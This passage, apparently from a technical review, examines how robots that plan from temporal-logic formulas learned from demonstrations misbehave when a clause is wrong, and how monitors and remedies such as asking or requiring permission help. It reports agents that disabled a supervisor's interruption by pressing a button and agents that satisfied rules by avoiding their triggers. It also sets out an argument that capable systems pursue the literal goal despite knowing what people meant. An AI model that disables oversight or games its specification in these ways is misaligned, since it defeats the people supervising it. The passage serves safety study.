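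The accidental clause is "visit water", from Jha and Rushby's scenario. Suppose the robot has learned the full task and its only error is to add this clause. The only water lies at the end of a path that runs beside lava for 20 steps, and the robot survives the path with probability (31/32)²⁰ = 0.53. A safe dry route has value 0 because it never touches water. The robot therefore takes the path despite a 47% chance of lava, and would take it even if the chance were 99%. The all-or-nothing value prevents a planner from trading lava against speed, but it also prevents the planner from giving up a clause learned by accident from the demonstrations in order to avoid lava. A learned reward with a small accidental bonus for water would do less harm here, because the penalty for lava could outweigh the bonus.

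Fahim and colleagues obtained the reversed implication G(AC ⇒ occupied) instead of G((hot ∧ occupied) ⇒ X AC). They did not run a controller on the learned rule, but an example shows how one would behave. Suppose the controller decides at each step whether to run the air conditioning at the next, and a person in the room has a 5% chance of leaving before then. Cooling for 20 steps satisfies the learned rule with probability 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, and never cooling satisfies it with certainty, so a controller that maximizes this probability would leave people in a hot room.

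The learned rule even forbids cooling that the true rule requires. If the room is hot and occupied and the person then leaves, the true rule requires cooling at the next step, when the room is empty. Fahim and colleagues see an advantage in a rule that prevents cooling before anyone arrives, but a planner can do that most reliably by switching the system off permanently.

Bacchiani observed trained agents satisfying "if ... then" rules by avoiding the "if". In a version of the Taxi task, a taxi that triggered a maintenance warning later had to visit a maintenance location. Every trained policy avoided the warning, so none ever made the visit. In another simulation, an agent could cross a frozen lake by two equally short routes, only one of which triggered a duty to visit a reset tile. Bacchiani found that the share of successful runs in which the duty made no difference was on average 0.24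 higher for agents that received a reward of 1 only for satisfying the formula than for comparable policies. Avoiding the trigger is legitimate if the rule is right, although the agent has then never practised the response. If the rule is reversed, avoiding the trigger can be all that the agent does wrong.

A vacuity check on the finished controller can detect this pattern. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a tool that checks a rule G(a ⇒ b) and also checks whether G ¬a holds, meaning that a never happens. For the controller that never cools, the second check would show that the air conditioning never comes on.

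A robot with the correct formula can still fail if it misjudges where a proposition holds. Suppose a wall of 30 lava tiles separates the robot from the charger, and a detector independently mistakes 2% of lava tiles for plain ones. The probability of at least one false gap is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. If a gap anywhere in the wall would offer a shortcut, a planner that breaks ties in favour of short routes will head for one, so the robot has a 45% chance of driving into lava. This risk is much higher than the error rate per tile because the planner searches the whole wall for a gap.

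Quartey describes several ways this can happen. Misclassified objects are the main source of error in his grounding step, and users can inspect the results in 3D but cannot correct them interactively. The system judges "left of" from the origin of its map, so a person facing the other way may mean the object on the other side. The robot's own actions can also make its map out of date. If it moves a ball from under a table and then plans with the old map, it will look for the ball under the table. In a later chapter, Quartey trains skills that report which propositions hold. On two simulated kitchen tasks, these reports were 82% to 91% accurate on average, depending on the network and training method.

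### Joining formulas

If a formula joins ten clauses and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten are right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For the dinner-table formula, which has 12 parts, the figure would be 54%. For a ten-clause formula to be right 95% of the time, each clause would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. However, the errors may not be independent. The whole formula is right 95% of the time if the errors always occur together, as when one missing proposition spoils all ten clauses, but only 50% of the time if no two errors ever coincide.

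A wrong clause may also have no effect on a particular map. Suppose each wrong clause changes the robot's behaviour on one map in ten. The chance that a given clause is wrong and changes behaviour on a given map is then 0.5%, so about 95% of robots (0.995¹⁰) would pass a trial on a single map, although 40% have a wrong formula that can change their behaviour on another.

### When no run can satisfy the formula

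Clauses learned separately can contradict each other. For example, one set of demonstrations might yield "visit water" and another "never touch water". A formula can also be impossible to satisfy on a particular map, as "visit water" is where there is no water. Every run then has the value 0, so all policies tie and the formula ranks waiting no higher than driving through lava. Similarly, once wind has pushed the robot onto lava, H ¬red is false for the rest of the run, so the formula does not penalize entering a second lava tile.

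A very small chance of success can be more dangerous than none. Suppose the robot can succeed only by dashing between lava tiles, which works 1% of the time. A planner that maximises the probability of success gives the dash a value of 0.01 and staying put a value of 0, so it chooses the dash.

Some conflicts appear only when the environment behaves in a particular way. *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example in which the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the agent then chooses a whole number y. The formula has two clauses:

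- if x is below 2, y must be above 1 at the next step;
- if x is at least 2, y must be below x at the same step.

If x is 1 and then 2, the agent must choose a whole number y between 1 and 2 at the second step, and there is none. If y could be a fraction, 1.5 would work. A consistency check that looks for a single satisfying trace finds nothing wrong, because many traces satisfy both clauses. The agent still fails, since it does not control x.

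Software that constructs strategies can report that none exists. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014) looks for minimal explanations of such failures in robot specifications, and *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (2014) studies how to revise a specification as little as possible. The smallest revision may still be the wrong one, because dropping "visit water" and dropping "never touch water" are equally small changes and only the person knows which clause was unintended.

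Agents that learn by trial and error can fail to satisfy even an achievable formula when they are rewarded only at the end. On two of Bacchiani's grids, the agent had to visit coloured tiles in order while avoiding walls and either bombs or a moving enemy. With a reward of 1 at the end of each episode that satisfied the formula, it found no satisfying policy in any of 28 training runs on the first grid or 11 on the second, and extending the training to two million episodes did not help. When Bacchiani added rewards for progress through the formula, all 39 runs succeeded.

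Those extra rewards don't help when the formula is impossible to satisfy. Bacchiani proves that with them, an agent's expected total reward is c + k · P(the formula holds), where c and k are constants. If the probability is 0 for every policy, every policy has the same expected total. A measure of partial success, such as the one Kasenberg and Scheutz use, would still rank the policies. An engineer can also specify a fallback, such as "stop and report", but must choose it carefully, because a robot that stops in deep water may be worse off than one that keeps going.

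### Monitors that share the error

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a run in progress and raises an alarm or blocks an action. A monitor built from the learned formula tracks the same automaton as the planner, so it accepts the same mistakes. It still catches faults in execution, such as when a gust pushes the robot onto lava. The table compares this monitor with a separate rule, "no charging while wet", written by someone who knows about batteries.

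| Event | Monitor built from the learned formula | Separate rule, same colour sensor | Separate rule, own moisture sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| wind pushes the robot onto lava | alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| the formula lacks the drying rule, and the robot charges wet | no alarm | alarm | alarm |
| the colour sensor misses a water tile, and the robot charges wet | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |

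The separate rule helps because it comes from different evidence. If the learner and an independent author each miss the drying rule 10% of the time, both miss it 1% of the time. If the author relies on the same five demonstrations as the learner, both may miss it nearly 10% of the time. But a separate rule covers only the dangers its author thought of, as the first row shows.

*Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference* (2021) describes a monitor that predicts where a moving robot will go next by inferring its intention. The monitor assigns probabilities to formulas built from given patterns. If the robot's real intention fits none of the patterns, the monitor predicts from the wrong formulas and may warn too late.

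*Bounded Loops* (2026), which concerns software around AI agents, points out that handwritten checks can also pass for the wrong reason, and that their users, unlike engineers who use model checkers, have no tool to detect this. For example, the rule "block charging if moisture exceeds 50" never triggers if the sensor reports a fraction between 0 and 1. An engineer can find this out by wetting the robot on purpose and seeing whether the rule triggers.

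### Wrong formulas compared with wrong rewards

Bacchiani's results allow a limited comparison with numerical rewards. In one simulation, a supervisor sometimes interrupts the agent on its way to a goal, and the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. Agents trained on the ordinary task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs. Agents trained on the formula F goal ∧ G ¬button never pressed it and reached the goal half the time, the best possible rate without the button.

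The formula did better here because it contained a requirement that the reward left out. A planner given only F goal would press the button too, because that raises its chance of reaching the goal. A reward with a large enough penalty for pressing the button would stop the agent from doing so. The experiment therefore shows the effect of leaving out a requirement, which would be much the same in a formula or a reward.

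A water-tank simulation gave a similar result. The best policy for the task reward earned more reward than the policies trained on the formula, but it satisfied the rules on water levels and valve switching less often. Bad behaviour can also occur when the objective is adequate but training hasn't found the best policy. In a third simulation, drinking whisky on the way to some gold makes the agent's later actions unreliable. The best policy for the task reward avoids the whisky, but only 27 of 50 training runs produced an agent that reliably did so until Bacchiani trained for longer. All of these simulated worlds are small, and people wrote the formulas, so the results don't show how often inferred formulas cause such failures.

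There is less evidence from formulas that a program inferred from demonstrations. The clearest case is the table-setting robot of Shah, Li and Shah, which often broke an order rule that was missing from its most probable formula. The behaviour described above for the reversed rule is deduced from the formula rather than observed. Quartey's failures did happen, but his formulas came from instructions.

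*The Value Learning Problem*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reasons by analogy about much more capable systems. It imagines a superintelligent system told to cure cancer without harming the patient. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. The paper adds that a system may understand what people meant and still pursue the goal it was given, much as people understand the evolutionary function of sex and use contraception anyway. The argument applies to formulas as much as to rewards, since a stronger planner finds more ways to satisfy either. The gridworld results are consistent with the argument, but they can't show how a superintelligent system would behave.

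### Asking, revising and undoing

A robot can stop and ask before it acts. It should ask when the probability that its formula is wrong, multiplied by the harm that the answer would prevent, exceeds the harm of interrupting someone. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rule is missing, and that a ruined battery counts as a loss of 200 and an interruption as a loss of 2. The expected loss from not asking is 10, so the robot should ask. An overconfident learner that puts the chance at 0.5% expects a loss of 1 and doesn't ask. A learner whose candidate class excludes the drying rule puts the chance at 0. Asking therefore helps only with doubts that the learner can represent. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) call intervention triggered by uncertainty immature.

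Quartey's system checks every translation with the user, even when the robot is not in doubt. It shows the user the object descriptions it has extracted and an English version of the automaton, and it translates the instruction again if the user objects. This takes a person's attention for every task, and the experiments on reading formulas suggest that people would miss some errors.

Revising the formula after an objection takes less attention, but the first objection may come after the damage. An objection can also be ambiguous. If the robot charges while wet and its owner objects, the new rule could be "dry off first", "never enter water" or "never use that charger". A learner biased toward strict formulas may forbid entering water, while one that makes the smallest possible change may rule out only that run. Asking the owner further questions about particular runs can distinguish these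 rules, but takes more of the owner's time.

*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) presents a related repair method for robots. It detects when the environment violates an assumption in the specification, then relaxes the assumption and adds new skills so that the robot can finish. The method worked on a physical robot in a factory-like setting, but it cannot help once the current state breaks a hard safety rule, for example when an obstacle moves into an aisle where the robot already is. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models for similar repairs. Both methods correct assumptions about the environment and don't change the task itself, so neither would add a missing drying rule.

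The third remedy is to let the robot act freely only where it can undo the result. The charging robot could enter water, because it can dry off again, but would need permission to connect to the charger. It would ask one question per run, just before the error could do lasting harm. The main advantage over asking when uncertain is that this restriction works even if the robot is certain of its formula.

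Requiring permission for irreversible actions also has drawbacks. Pouring, cutting and delivering are hard to undo, so a robot that needs permission for each of them may be little faster than doing the job by hand. Somebody must also decide which actions are reversible, and that depends on the action model. If the model omits that a door locks behind the robot, the robot will treat going through as reversible. Nobody restricted actions this way in the gridworld or table-setting experiments, so the case for doing so with learned formulas rests on argument. Researchers could test it by giving robots formulas with known missing clauses, then counting the harmful runs that a permission step prevents and the questions it adds.
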